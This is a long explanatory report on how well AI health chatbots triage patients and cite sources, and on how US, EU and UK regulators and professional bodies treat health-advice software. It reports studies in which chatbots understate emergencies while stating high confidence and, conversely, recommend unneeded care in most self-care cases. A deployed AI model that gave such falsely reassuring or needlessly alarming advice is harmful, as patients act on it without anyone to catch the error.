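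OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower disputed the results, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The prompt made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and didn't let it ask questions, whereas a real conversation can continue.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, investigated this objection by giving the same cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the four emergency cases behind the 51.6% figure, the share of answers scored as not urgent enough depended heavily on the format:

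| How the question was put | How the model answered | Scored as not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Chosen letter | 16.7% |
| Original wording, without the answer rules | Free text | 35.4% |
| A patient's own style | Free text | 50.0% |
| A patient's own style | Single letter | 20.8% |

The 50% makes the free-text errors look worse than they were. When the ketoacidosis case was given without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scoring counted this as care within 24 to 48 hours. A doctor who reviewed two of these emergency answers considered both appropriate and safe.

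OpenAI's objection is therefore partly right, and 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use. But scores were poor in every format on the asthma case without test results. The reviewing doctor doubted, however, that this case clearly needed an emergency department. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also couldn't test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in their region, and they never let a conversation continue past the first answer. They consider a test with scripted patient replies the most important experiment still missing.

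Newer models still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers 50 high-risk responses from each model to respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 8% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that doctors found fewer missed warning signs in answers from GPT-5.5 Instant than in those from older models or other doctors. That comparison used representative health conversations, so it doesn't give a miss rate for emergencies.

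A chatbot's stated confidence doesn't help people spot these errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots understated the urgency of an emergency 23 times and reported high confidence every time. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of all their ratings, so the label gave almost no information about whether a rating was correct.

### What happens when ordinary people ask

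A chatbot that gives good advice when it has a complete description of a case may do worse when a patient has to describe it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial at the University of Oxford. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults everyday medical scenarios and asked what care each one called for, from self-care to an ambulance. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or any source they would normally use at home, most often a search engine or a trusted website.

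Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. For people using the same models, the figures were below 34.5% and below 44.2%. These people chose the right level of care about as often as people using their usual sources, but named a relevant condition less often. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was, so the chatbots didn't correct people's own false reassurance.

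One reason may be that users left out important information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations the team read closely. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The trial took place in late 2024, and all three models are now old. Better models should ask better questions and give more consistent advice. But the team found that a model's scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well people did with it, so a higher exam score is weak evidence that a newer model would solve the problem.

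Neither the Oxford trial nor the ChatGPT Health test compared answers with and without citations. The nearest evidence comes from Command R+, which searched the web before answering. It mentioned a relevant condition in 73.2% of conversations, more often than the other two models, yet its users were no better at choosing the right level of care. ChatGPT Health was prompted to use only the information in the message, which would have discouraged it from consulting a guideline. These studies therefore can't establish whether citations would have prevented the errors, but they do show that people can see the right information and still make the wrong decision.

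### The harm of needless alarm

An assistant could avoid nearly all false reassurance by sending everyone to hospital, but this would do harm. Unnecessary visits cost money, cause worry, and can lead to tests that carry risks. Crowded emergency departments delay care for people who are seriously ill. Patients who receive too many warnings may also start ignoring them.

ChatGPT Health recommended more care than necessary in 83 of 128 responses (64.8%) to cases that people could manage at home. Most of these patients would have made an unneeded appointment, and none would have gone to an emergency department. An accurate, properly sourced list of possible complications can also frighten someone out of an operation they need. When Wong and colleagues searched for the complications of 28 procedures, only 4% of Google's answers and 5% of Perplexity's gave any figures on how rare the complications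 were.

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) measured both errors, missed care and unnecessary care, in 11 models. Missed care means the patient needed a professional and the model didn't recommend one. Unnecessary care means the model recommended one when self-care or a further question would have been right. The test revealed each patient's details in stages and recorded what the model advised at each stage. It was run once with only the patient's words and once with a short added instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

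| Model | Missed care, no instruction | Missed care, with instruction | Unnecessary care, no instruction | Unnecessary care, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 5.5% | 43.1% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.8% | 4.8% | 34.1% | 48.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.2% | 17.8% | 61.8% | 35.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 78.8% | 63.7% | 6.5% | 14.6% |

With the instruction, GPT-5.5's rate of missed care fell by 17.8 percentage points and its rate of unnecessary care rose by 13.8. This trade-off looks favorable partly because more than half of the test situations called for professional care. If only 100 of every 1,000 people asking needed it, the same changes would prevent about 18 missed cases and cause about 124 unnecessary referrals, or roughly seven for each missed case prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the missed cases are.

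Asking a question first could reduce both errors, but the models usually didn't. When the right step was to ask for more information, they did so 19.0% of the time without the instruction and 33.5% with it. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and classified the answers, so the exact figures may reflect its tendencies.

### Why reassurance needs stronger support

Ramaswamy and colleagues call the two risks asymmetric, because a missed emergency can be fatal while excess caution mainly increases the use of health services. Wrong reassurance is also harder to correct. A healthy person who sees a doctor unnecessarily will usually learn that nothing is wrong, but someone who is wrongly reassured stays at home, where no doctor can notice the mistake. The chatbot may not get a chance to correct it either, since Hua and colleagues point out that premature reassurance can stop people from mentioning further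 symptoms.

Reassurance also takes more evidence to justify than a warning does. One reliable page can support "Chest pain can be a sign of a heart attack", but "Your chest pain is nothing to worry about" needs evidence against every serious cause in that person. No general page can provide this, because it was written without knowledge of the patient. A rule that asks for one supporting source per sentence therefore wrongly applies the same standard to both statements.

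The chance of illness that justifies seeing a doctor depends on how much harm a missed illness does compared with an unnecessary visit. If missing the illness does 50 times as much harm, a visit is worthwhile when the chance of illness is above 1 in 51. In the earlier example, a member of the public with a 1 in 393 chance after a normal result can reasonably stay at home, but someone at raised risk with a 1 in 33 chance after the same result should see a doctor. For a mild illness that clears up on its own, the threshold would be much higher, and the assistant could reassure both of them.

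Warnings can also keep people from care they need. Someone who reads a frightening list of side effects may stop taking a drug that prevents heart attacks or refuse a vaccine for their child. The stricter requirement should therefore apply to any answer that could lead someone to go without needed care, whether it reassures or alarms them.

To meet that requirement, an answer should explain whom the reassurance covers, which facts about the reader would change it, and which symptoms mean the reader should get help. A closing line such as "see a doctor if you are concerned" is not enough, because the answer has just given the reader a reason not to be concerned.

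## What regulators require

No US federal rule requires a chatbot to explain its health answers to patients, or even to cite a source. The closest thing to an attribution requirement is an exemption for software that advises doctors and nurses. The FDA regulates some software as a medical device, and software that advises clinicians is exempt only if, among other conditions, they can check the basis of its advice for themselves.

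### The FDA's test of independent review

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January and corrected on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets it. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests and sensors.
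- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software when deciding about a patient.

Suppose a company sells doctors a tool that reads a patient's age and history from the medical record and lists options for preventing a first heart attack. For a woman of 67, it advises against starting aspirin. The tool uses no images or sensor signals, works on medical information and advises a professional, so only independent review is in doubt. To satisfy that condition, the FDA recommends that the company tell doctors:

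- what the tool is for, who should use it and for which patients
- which facts about the patient it needs and how to obtain them
- in plain language, how the developers built and tested the method, including the data they relied on and the results of validation studies
- which facts about this patient the tool used, and which were missing or unexpected

The missing facts could determine whether aspirin is appropriate. If the record doesn't show whether the woman has ever had a stomach ulcer, the doctor needs to know that this information is missing, because having had one would raise her risk of bleeding.

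The guidance also says the company should identify the sources and make them available to the doctor, for example "clinical practice guidelines with the date or version". A date would help a doctor notice that a tool was still using the 2016 aspirin advice.

The FDA also expects medical information such as studies and guidelines to be reliable, supported by evidence and "not omitting material information". An answer that mentioned aspirin's benefit but left out the Task Force's advice against starting it would not meet that expectation. In the FDA's model example of a tool that ranks treatments, the tool briefly summarises each study's strength, with details such as the number of patients and whether the study was randomised. In another example, the tool shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria, which helps the doctor judge whether the evidence applies.

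Two of the FDA's examples show that a company could change whether its software counts as a medical device largely by adding the right references. Both tools take a patient's diagnosis and demographic details, use a database of clinical studies and give a doctor a ranked list of treatments. The first, which ranks chemotherapy drugs, is not a device because it identifies the full study reports, summarises their strength and shows which studies best match the patient. The second ranks treatments for depression. It counts as a device because it doesn't provide the full reports, identify the best-matching studies or show warnings from the product labels.

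References alone aren't enough, though. Another example tool, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA treats it as a device because doctors can't tell exactly which information it uses, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

No amount of documentation exempts software meant for urgent decisions, such as an alarm for stroke or sepsis. A doctor with minutes to act is unlikely to have time to review the sources, and the FDA considers automation bias worse under time pressure.

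The FDA's approach relies on doctors to catch errors and sets no minimum for how often the sources must support the recommendations. If a tool's citations failed to support a third of its statements, the company could still argue that doctors had everything they needed to find the errors. The guidance mentions usability testing only for some products. The condition of independent review is set by law, but the guidance is not binding, so a company may meet that condition in a different way from the one the FDA recommends.

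It is unclear how the condition applies to language models, since none of the FDA's examples is a chatbot. The FDA refers to the studies "being relied upon", which suggests that a page found after the answer was written wouldn't count. But a model that retrieves a guideline before answering also draws on its training, and no company can list the training documents behind a particular sentence. Under a strict interpretation, nearly every AI tool that gives doctors recommendations would be a device. Under a looser one, the retrieved pages would count as the basis if a doctor could confirm the recommendation from them. The looser interpretation seems more workable, but it is safe only if someone measures how often the pages support the answers.

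Sourcing can also affect how strictly the FDA enforces its rules. The agency interprets "supporting" a doctor to mean offering options, so it considers a tool that gives one specific answer to be a device. It doesn't intend to enforce the rules when only one option is clinically appropriate, but this leniency doesn't cover a tool that bases a specific diagnostic recommendation on information that nobody can trace to accepted sources.

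### Why chatbots for patients escape

The exemption covers only software for professionals. According to the FDA, software that supports or provides recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. If the company turned its aspirin tool into an app for the 67-year-old woman, the app would not be exempt even if it dated its sources and listed the missing facts.

Read literally, this would make many health chatbots regulated devices. In practice, the FDA largely leaves general chatbots alone, partly because software is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The maker's claims are the main evidence of that intent. OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Such a disclaimer makes it harder for the FDA to bring a case, but the agency can also consider how a company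 designs and promotes its product.

The FDA also uses enforcement discretion, which means choosing not to enforce rules that may apply. Its policy on medical apps lists functions it considers low-risk enough for this, including using a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a professional. The errors on severe asthma in the ChatGPT Health test suggest that this function isn't always low-risk, even allowing for the test's flaws.

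A separate policy on general wellness exempts low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle, such as an app that gives sleep tips. In January 2026, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said software that simply provides information could do so without FDA regulation.

The difference between information and a recommendation can be small. "The Task Force advises people 60 or older not to start aspirin" is information, while "You shouldn't start aspirin" is a recommendation. A chatbot can write both in the same answer, and the woman would probably act on them in the same way.

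A regulator could set requirements for how a chatbot cites its sources without approving every possible answer in advance, which would be impossible. There is a reasonable case for leaving chatbots unregulated, because people have always read health books and websites that no regulator approved, and US law strongly protects the publication of information. But unlike a book, a chatbot can use a person's age, symptoms and blood results to write advice for them.

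The FDA currently expects the most from tools for doctors, who are best able to judge a source, and very little from general chatbots for patients. The exemption gives companies no incentive to improve the citations that patients see, because products for patients can't qualify for it, however good their citations are.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

The FDA has started to reconsider its approach. On 18 August 2026, it published a discussion paper seeking views on how to assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI (AI that produces text or other content), evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The agency had already published several documents on AI in devices, but Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA had not set out a comprehensive regulatory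 vision.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices doesn't set binding rules. It contains 26 questions, proposes no policy changes and does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority to adopt its ideas, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Comments were due by 19 October. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance. No device now on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, according to the same outlet, so the FDA has little direct experience to draw on.

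The paper suggests rating each function on two scales: how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. The independence scale runs from giving non-directive information, to giving information that directs a person's actions, to acting without supervision. A general explanation of how aspirin works would rank low on this scale, and "start taking 81 mg a day" would rank higher. Neither scale measures whether a reader can trace the output to a source.

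The paper's discussion of patients could matter more. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that functions for patients may need tighter controls, because people without medical expertise are less able to recognise errors. This would partly correct the present imbalance, but only for products that the FDA treats as devices. If general chatbots can still avoid device regulation through their disclaimers, the tighter controls would not cover the systems that most patients use.

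According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's paper lists retrieval strategies among the features that can change a device over time, along with the model, the prompts and the safeguards. Retrieval is sensible to monitor because, in the MedCite tests, adding a second search greatly improved GPT-4o's citations without any change to the model. A regulator that checked only the model could miss an equally large decline. A company could also make its tool's advice outdated just by adding old guidelines to the collection it searches.

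### The source-attribute rule and its repeal

Another US agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), has had rules about citations since 2012. ONC runs a certification programme for the software that holds patients' health records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. The 2012 requirements for decision support included displaying a source attribute or bibliographic citation (ONC, 2025).

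The office replaced those requirements with a much longer list of "source attributes", which developers had to support by the end of 2024 to keep an important certification. Despite the name, most source attributes describe the software, not the documents behind its advice. ONC (2024) counts 13 attributes for evidence-based tools and 31 for predictive tools. Evidence-based tools, such as an alert that follows the Task Force's aspirin advice, apply fixed rules and often follow guidelines. Predictive tools, such as a score that estimates a patient's chance of sepsis, use patterns learned from data.

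The 13 items for evidence-based tools, set out in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), come closest to source attribution as a patient or doctor would understand it. Four of them cover:

- a bibliographic citation of the research or guideline
- the developer who turned it into software
- who paid for that work
- the dates of release and revision

The other nine record whether the rule uses particular facts about the patient, such as date of birth, sex or race. For an aspirin alert, the citation and dates would show whether it followed the 2016 or the 2022 statement.

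The 31 items for predictive tools work more like a product label:

| Subject | Number of items |
|---|---|
| Developer, funding and type of output | 4 |
| Intended use, patients, users and role in decisions | 4 |
| Uses to avoid and known risks | 2 |
| Training data and inputs | 4 |
| Steps taken to make the output fair | 2 |
| Testing on outside data | 4 |
| Measured performance | 5 |
| Monitoring after installation | 4 |
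| Updates and corrections | 2 |

Only one of the 31 items called for references, to studies of whether the tool improved outcomes such as deaths or length of hospital stay. For 11 items, including all those about testing on outside data, the developer could meet the requirement by stating that no information was available. The software met the rule if it showed the attributes to "a limited set of identified users", which meant that many nurses and doctors might never see them, and the rule gave patients no access.

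In December 2024, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to ask for the source attributes. A year later, the office proposed removing all of them, for both kinds of tool. ONC gave several reasons:

- Developers reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information.
- The office knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed an attribute.
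- It had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis detection, and found no sign of the expected benefits.
- The requirements applied to certified record software but not to many other technology companies that make similar AI.
- Removing them would encourage innovation and fit the Trump administration's AI policy.

The lack of evidence is a weak reason for repealing the label requirements. They had been in force for less than a year, and hospitals had little reason to publish counts of who opened a label. Low readership among clinicians also doesn't make a label useless. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post critical of the repeal, reports that a large majority of commenters opposed removing the label. Some pointed out that its main readers are the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software.

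The complaint about uneven rules is fairer. A developer of health record software had to document its sepsis score, while a technology company with a similar product outside the programme did not. Extending the requirement to companies outside the programme would also have fixed this, but the office acknowledged that its legal powers are limited.

The office announced the final rule on 26 October 2026. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule removed 14 certification criteria, revised seven and left 39 unchanged. The requirement for the 31 items for predictive tools will end on 28 December, as will a duty to manage the tools' risks.

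The rule appears to eliminate the citation items for evidence-based tools as well. Pennic lists paragraph (iv) among those eliminated, and that paragraph contains the items for both kinds of tool. However, Pennic and Nonalgorithmic both describe the change as one to predictive tools, and Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the office scaled back its original proposal considerably. If the whole paragraph is removed, certified software will be able to show a doctor an aspirin alert without naming the guideline behind it or giving its date.

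Many developers will probably keep the citations, since they have already built the feature and doctors may expect it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts, which would work best for large hospitals with the bargaining power to insist on them. The FDA's exemption also gives developers a reason to keep identifying their sources, because a tool that hides the basis for its recommendations may count as a device.

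### Advertising law and state laws

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, requires companies to have "competent and reliable scientific evidence" before they advertise a health benefit. Under its *Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2022), this generally means randomised controlled trials in people. The standard covers implied as well as stated claims, and it applies to health apps as well as pills.

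The standard applies to claims a company makes to sell something. A supplement maker that advertises a pill for preventing heart attacks needs trials to support that claim. The standard is much harder to apply when a chatbot tells a user that the same pill works, because the chatbot's developer usually isn't selling the pill. That could change if the supplement maker had paid for the recommendation.

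The developer must substantiate what it promises about the chatbot. A company that advertised "every answer backed by medical evidence" would need proof, and an audit of its citations could show that the promise was false. The FTC brought a similar case in 2025 against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In testing on general content, the detector was only 53% accurate. A company that promises nothing about its citations avoids this risk. The FTC could still argue that a misleading link is deceptive because placing a link beside a sentence implies that the source supports it. That seems reasonable, since readers do take links that way, but it would probably be a new use of the law.

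States have their own consumer protection laws. Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI system that summarises patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that such figures were probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement, the company denied wrongdoing but agreed that if it advertised such measures, it would explain what they meant and how it calculated them. The same remedy would suit claims about citations. Under it, a company that advertised "95% of statements sourced" would have to explain whether 95% of statements had a link or whether the linked sources supported 95% of them.

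State laws written specifically for AI mostly concern disclosure that AI is involved, or limits on what it may do:

- California requires clinics and hospitals to label AI-written messages about a patient's health unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. It also bars AI products from implying that they hold a health care licence.
- Texas requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care.
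- Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human.
- Illinois bars AI from providing therapy.

None of these laws requires AI answers to cite a source. A California clinic could send the 67-year-old woman a message about aspirin that was correctly labelled as AI-written and told her how to reach a human, and she would still have no way to tell that it repeated the 2016 advice.

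### Europe, the UK and the World Health Organization

Whether the European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers a product also depends on what the maker intends it to do. Software intended to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so an outside body must assess it before sale. The EU has no equivalent of the US exemption for software that lets doctors review the basis for its recommendations, so the aspirin tool for doctors would probably be a device there however well it cited its sources. Official guidance excludes software that only stores, transmits or searches for information.

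The maker of a device must present clinical evidence for the product as a whole, including a critical review of the relevant literature. The regulation doesn't require the software to cite a source for each answer. As in the US, general chatbots can avoid the regulation by not claiming a medical purpose.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including the main websites they collected. This summary could show that a model was trained on stem cell clinics' websites, but not which page influenced a particular answer. Since August 2026, the Act has also required chatbots to make clear that users are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

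The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. These systems must be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and must help the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias. Citations could help with both, but the Act doesn't require them. The duties were originally due to apply to AI in devices from August 2027, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone this to August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed that the duties no longer apply directly to medical devices.

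The Digital Services Act covers some systems that device law does not. It requires very large search engines, including Google's, to assess and reduce serious risks that their services pose to public health. AI Overviews are part of Google's search engine, so misleading summaries of liver tests could fall under that duty. The company can largely choose the remedy, so it could improve its citations or remove some summaries.

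In 2021, the EU's highest court ruled that incorrect health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian paper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. New EU liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly cover software. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong answer is a defect in the software or, like the horseradish advice, only wrong information.

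In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) takes a similar approach to the FDA. It said in 2023 that a language model is likely to be a medical device if its developers build, adapt or promote it for a medical purpose. A general model without such claims is unlikely to be one. The UK's device regulations don't require citations in answers. In September 2025, the agency set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

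The World Health Organization (WHO) published non-binding guidance on large AI models in health in January 2024, with more than 40 recommendations. It lists use by patients as one of the main applications and warns of false or incomplete answers and automation bias. It recommends that governments require independent audits after a model's release and that the auditors publish the results. These audits could include citation checks, but the WHO sets no standard for how often a source must support an answer.

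The main rules and guidance compare as follows, as of early December 2026:

| Rule | Who is covered | What must be shown | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support | Makers of software for clinicians who want to avoid device regulation | The basis of each recommendation, in a form that clinicians can review | Law; the FDA's detailed advice on sources is not binding |
| FDA policies on apps and wellness | Makers of low-risk software, including some for patients | No sources | Non-binding; the FDA chooses not to enforce some rules |
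| FDA discussion paper on generative AI | Makers of devices that use generative AI | Nothing yet | None |
| Source attributes, evidence-based tools | Developers of certified health record software | Citation, developer, funding, dates and use of patient data | Condition of voluntary certification; apparently ends 28 December 2026 |
| Source attributes, predictive tools | Developers of certified health record software | 31 facts about the tool, its data and its performance | Condition of voluntary certification; ends 28 December 2026 |
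| FTC standard for health claims | Companies advertising health products | Scientific evidence for the advertised claim, held before making it | Law against deception; the guidance explains how the FTC applies it |
| State AI laws | Varies; mainly health care providers and chatbot companies | Usually that AI is involved | Law in each state |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Makers of software with a medical purpose | Clinical evidence for the whole product | Law |
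| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers | A public summary of training content | Law; applies to new models since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers and users of AI in many medical devices | Enough information to interpret the output | Law; original start date August 2027, with a delay to 2028 planned |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large search engines and platforms | An assessment of risks to public health | Law |
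| UK device regulations | Makers of software with a medical purpose | Evidence that the product is safe and works as intended | Law |
| WHO guidance on large models | Governments, developers and health care providers | Published independent audits, where governments require them | None |

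## How demanding the attribution standard should be

No regulator sets a minimum for the citations that patients see, so each company sets its own. Doctors' organisations, charities and researchers have proposed standards that range from a printed warning to a closed library of approved pages.

### Five candidate standards

The weakest standard is a general disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes". Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher quoted by MIT News, argues that disclaimers "disrupt this automatic trust" and prompt people to think more critically. Tom Bishop of Anthony Nolan, a blood cancer charity, wants Google to make its warning much more prominent, according to the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*. Google replied that its summaries have a clear disclaimer and frequently mention seeking medical attention. A disclaimer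 is easy to add, but the same words appear under right and wrong answers, so they don't help a reader decide which answer to doubt.

The next standard is that every link must open. Google has described AI Overviews as a "jumping off point" for exploring links, so the links need to work. A program can check whether they open, but hardly anyone argues that working links are enough. Google appealed to a stronger standard when it defended its health summaries in January 2026, telling Gizmodo that its clinicians had found much of the disputed information to be "supported by high quality websites".

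A stricter standard requires a supporting source for every statement, which is how Liu, Zhang and Liang scored AI search engines. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, has moved towards this standard for clinical tools. Under its 2025 policy, AI tools should cite sources or back up their answers with data clinicians can review, HealthLeaders reports. In June 2026, the AMA also agreed to work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on a framework for "evidence attribution" (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*).

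A developer could go further and show a quotation with its date and the certainty of the evidence. Zhang and colleagues argue for quotations, and the AMA says in its 2026 policy that doctors may need to see how a tool's evidence was graded. Both had clinicians in mind, and patients would need the same information in plain words.

The last candidate allows answers only from an approved collection. Many UK health charities favour something close to this. The British Heart Foundation wants verified sources to remain a "first port of call", and the Patient Information Forum (PIF) has asked the UK government for a framework that directs people to trusted sources. *AI models providing health information must operate within a regulatory framework* (Randall, 2026), by PIF's director, describes a test of an AI agent that can read only PIF-certified content from five organisations. The agent answered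 testers' questions quickly and accessibly, but its answers got worse as it reached the limits of its library. Another closed-library tool, Lupus GPT, has answered 69,000 questions from people in 129 countries, which suggests the approach can work well for a single disease.

Restricting a chatbot to an approved collection doesn't guarantee that its answers match the pages it reads. It could still misstate excellent guidelines, so the restriction has to be combined with a rule that the pages must support the answer.

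### What developers promise in 2026

OpenAI promises doctors much more than it promises patients. Its help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians* promises verified US clinicians a free product whose citations include titles, journals, authors and publication dates. A spokesperson said the product limits web searches to trusted sources such as the FDA and major medical societies, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool*. The company also pledged "clear citations" in its product for hospitals, but Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Healthcare, a gen AI workspace* noted that OpenAI's press release didn't say whether any safeguards prevent invented sources.

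OpenAI made no such promise in its two launches for patients. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) and the July announcement of the wider release both emphasise testing by physicians. ChatGPT can still show links when it searches the web, but OpenAI has not committed to showing them in health answers. Patients, who are the least able to judge an answer, therefore have the weakest assurance about its sources.

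Google receives a billion health questions a day, according to PPC Land's *One billion health questions a day* (2026). The company says it aligns its models with clinical guidelines and grounds their answers in quality resources, and it works with medical companies in India and Japan on local sourcing. Tom's Guide's *We work to make broad improvements* reports that when critics sent Google misleading summaries, its clinicians compared them with the National Academy of Medicine's principles for credible sources. That check covers the publisher but not whether the page supports the answer. Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, an outside assessment, found that Google's AI features gave forums and social posts the same authority as medical institutions.

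Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare in January 2026 with a connection to PubMed, which lets professionals search the literature in Claude. The company said that for people who connect their own health records, Claude would include disclaimers, acknowledge uncertainty and direct them to professionals.

OpenEvidence, whose main users are clinicians, comes closest to an approved collection. AI Care Standard's *Evaluation Framework*, a questionnaire for organisations that use patient-facing AI, describes OpenEvidence as drawing on licensed journals such as *NEJM* and *JAMA*.

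None of these commitments sets a numerical standard, such as the minimum share of statements that the sources must support. An auditor who found that a third of Google's statements lacked support could embarrass the company but couldn't show that it had broken a commitment.

### The case for testing outcomes instead

A rival view is that patients need good advice, and source citations are only one way to get it. On this view, regulators should test the advice and let developers decide how to produce it.

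OpenAI largely works this way. By June 2026, physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and their feedback became scoring guides for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and whether an answer sends people to a doctor when it should. The company also monitors real health conversations for possible factual errors. It reported that the share of responses with at least one flagged problem had fallen by 71% in two months.

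Other groups have proposed tests of this kind. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US non-profit, published guidance on health advice chatbots in December 2025. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* includes comparing a chatbot's responses with reference answers and asking people which of two responses they prefer.

Liability is another way to judge results while leaving the method to the developer. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care providers have urged the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI. PIF reports that a German court has already found Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews because the court treated them as Google's own words.

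Outcome tests have a big advantage over citation checks, because a doctor who reads the whole answer can notice a missing warning and give credit for correct advice that has no source. But the "outcome" is usually a doctor's opinion of the text, and the Oxford trial showed that good answers from a model don't ensure good decisions by the people using it. The company also chooses what to publish. OpenAI's announcement of a 71% fall doesn't give the starting rate, so the drop could be from 10% of responses to 2.9%, or from 1% to 0.29%.

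A good average result on outcome tests also doesn't help a patient who has received a bad answer. A quotation from the source might, because she can compare it with the advice. Outcome tests alone would remove that protection, but they are still needed to catch omissions that citations would miss.

### The argument for a strict standard

The argument has four premises: health errors are harmful, readers can't judge an answer without help, sources let them or someone else judge it, and AI systems can supply those sources.

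The main objection to a strict standard is that leaving a question unanswered can also do harm. OpenAI's *Keeping Patients First* (2026), a policy proposal, reports that most health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, and that people in underserved rural areas send nearly 600,000 health messages a week. If a strict standard made the chatbot refuse half of these questions, some people would have nowhere else to turn. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument is still good. It supports answering people who have no doctor, but not giving them unsourced answers, because they also have nobody who might catch a mistake. When an assistant can't find a source, it should say so and give the safest next step, such as a nurse helpline. Anyone who enforces a strict standard should count refusals as well as errors.

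One objection to the second premise is that readers have some ability to tell true health information from false. In the experiment in Poland, people believed true health texts more than false ones, but the gap was only about half as large when the texts appeared as a ChatGPT conversation instead of an article.

One objection to the third premise, that sources let someone judge the answer, is that citations can make readers' judgement worse. As ScienceAlert puts it, "references look like proof", so a lay reader may trust an answer because it has a neat list of references that nobody has checked. This is a strong objection to requiring only that links open. It is much weaker against a rule that sources must support the answer, since readers would then usually be right to trust an impressive reference.

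Another objection is that sources help only if someone reads them, and hardly anyone clicks. Paywalls make this worse for tools that rely on licensed journals. But readers can see a quotation in the answer without clicking or subscribing, although a journal's licence may limit how much of an article a tool can show. Auditors and journalists can also read the sources on patients' behalf, as they did with the links to stem cell clinics.

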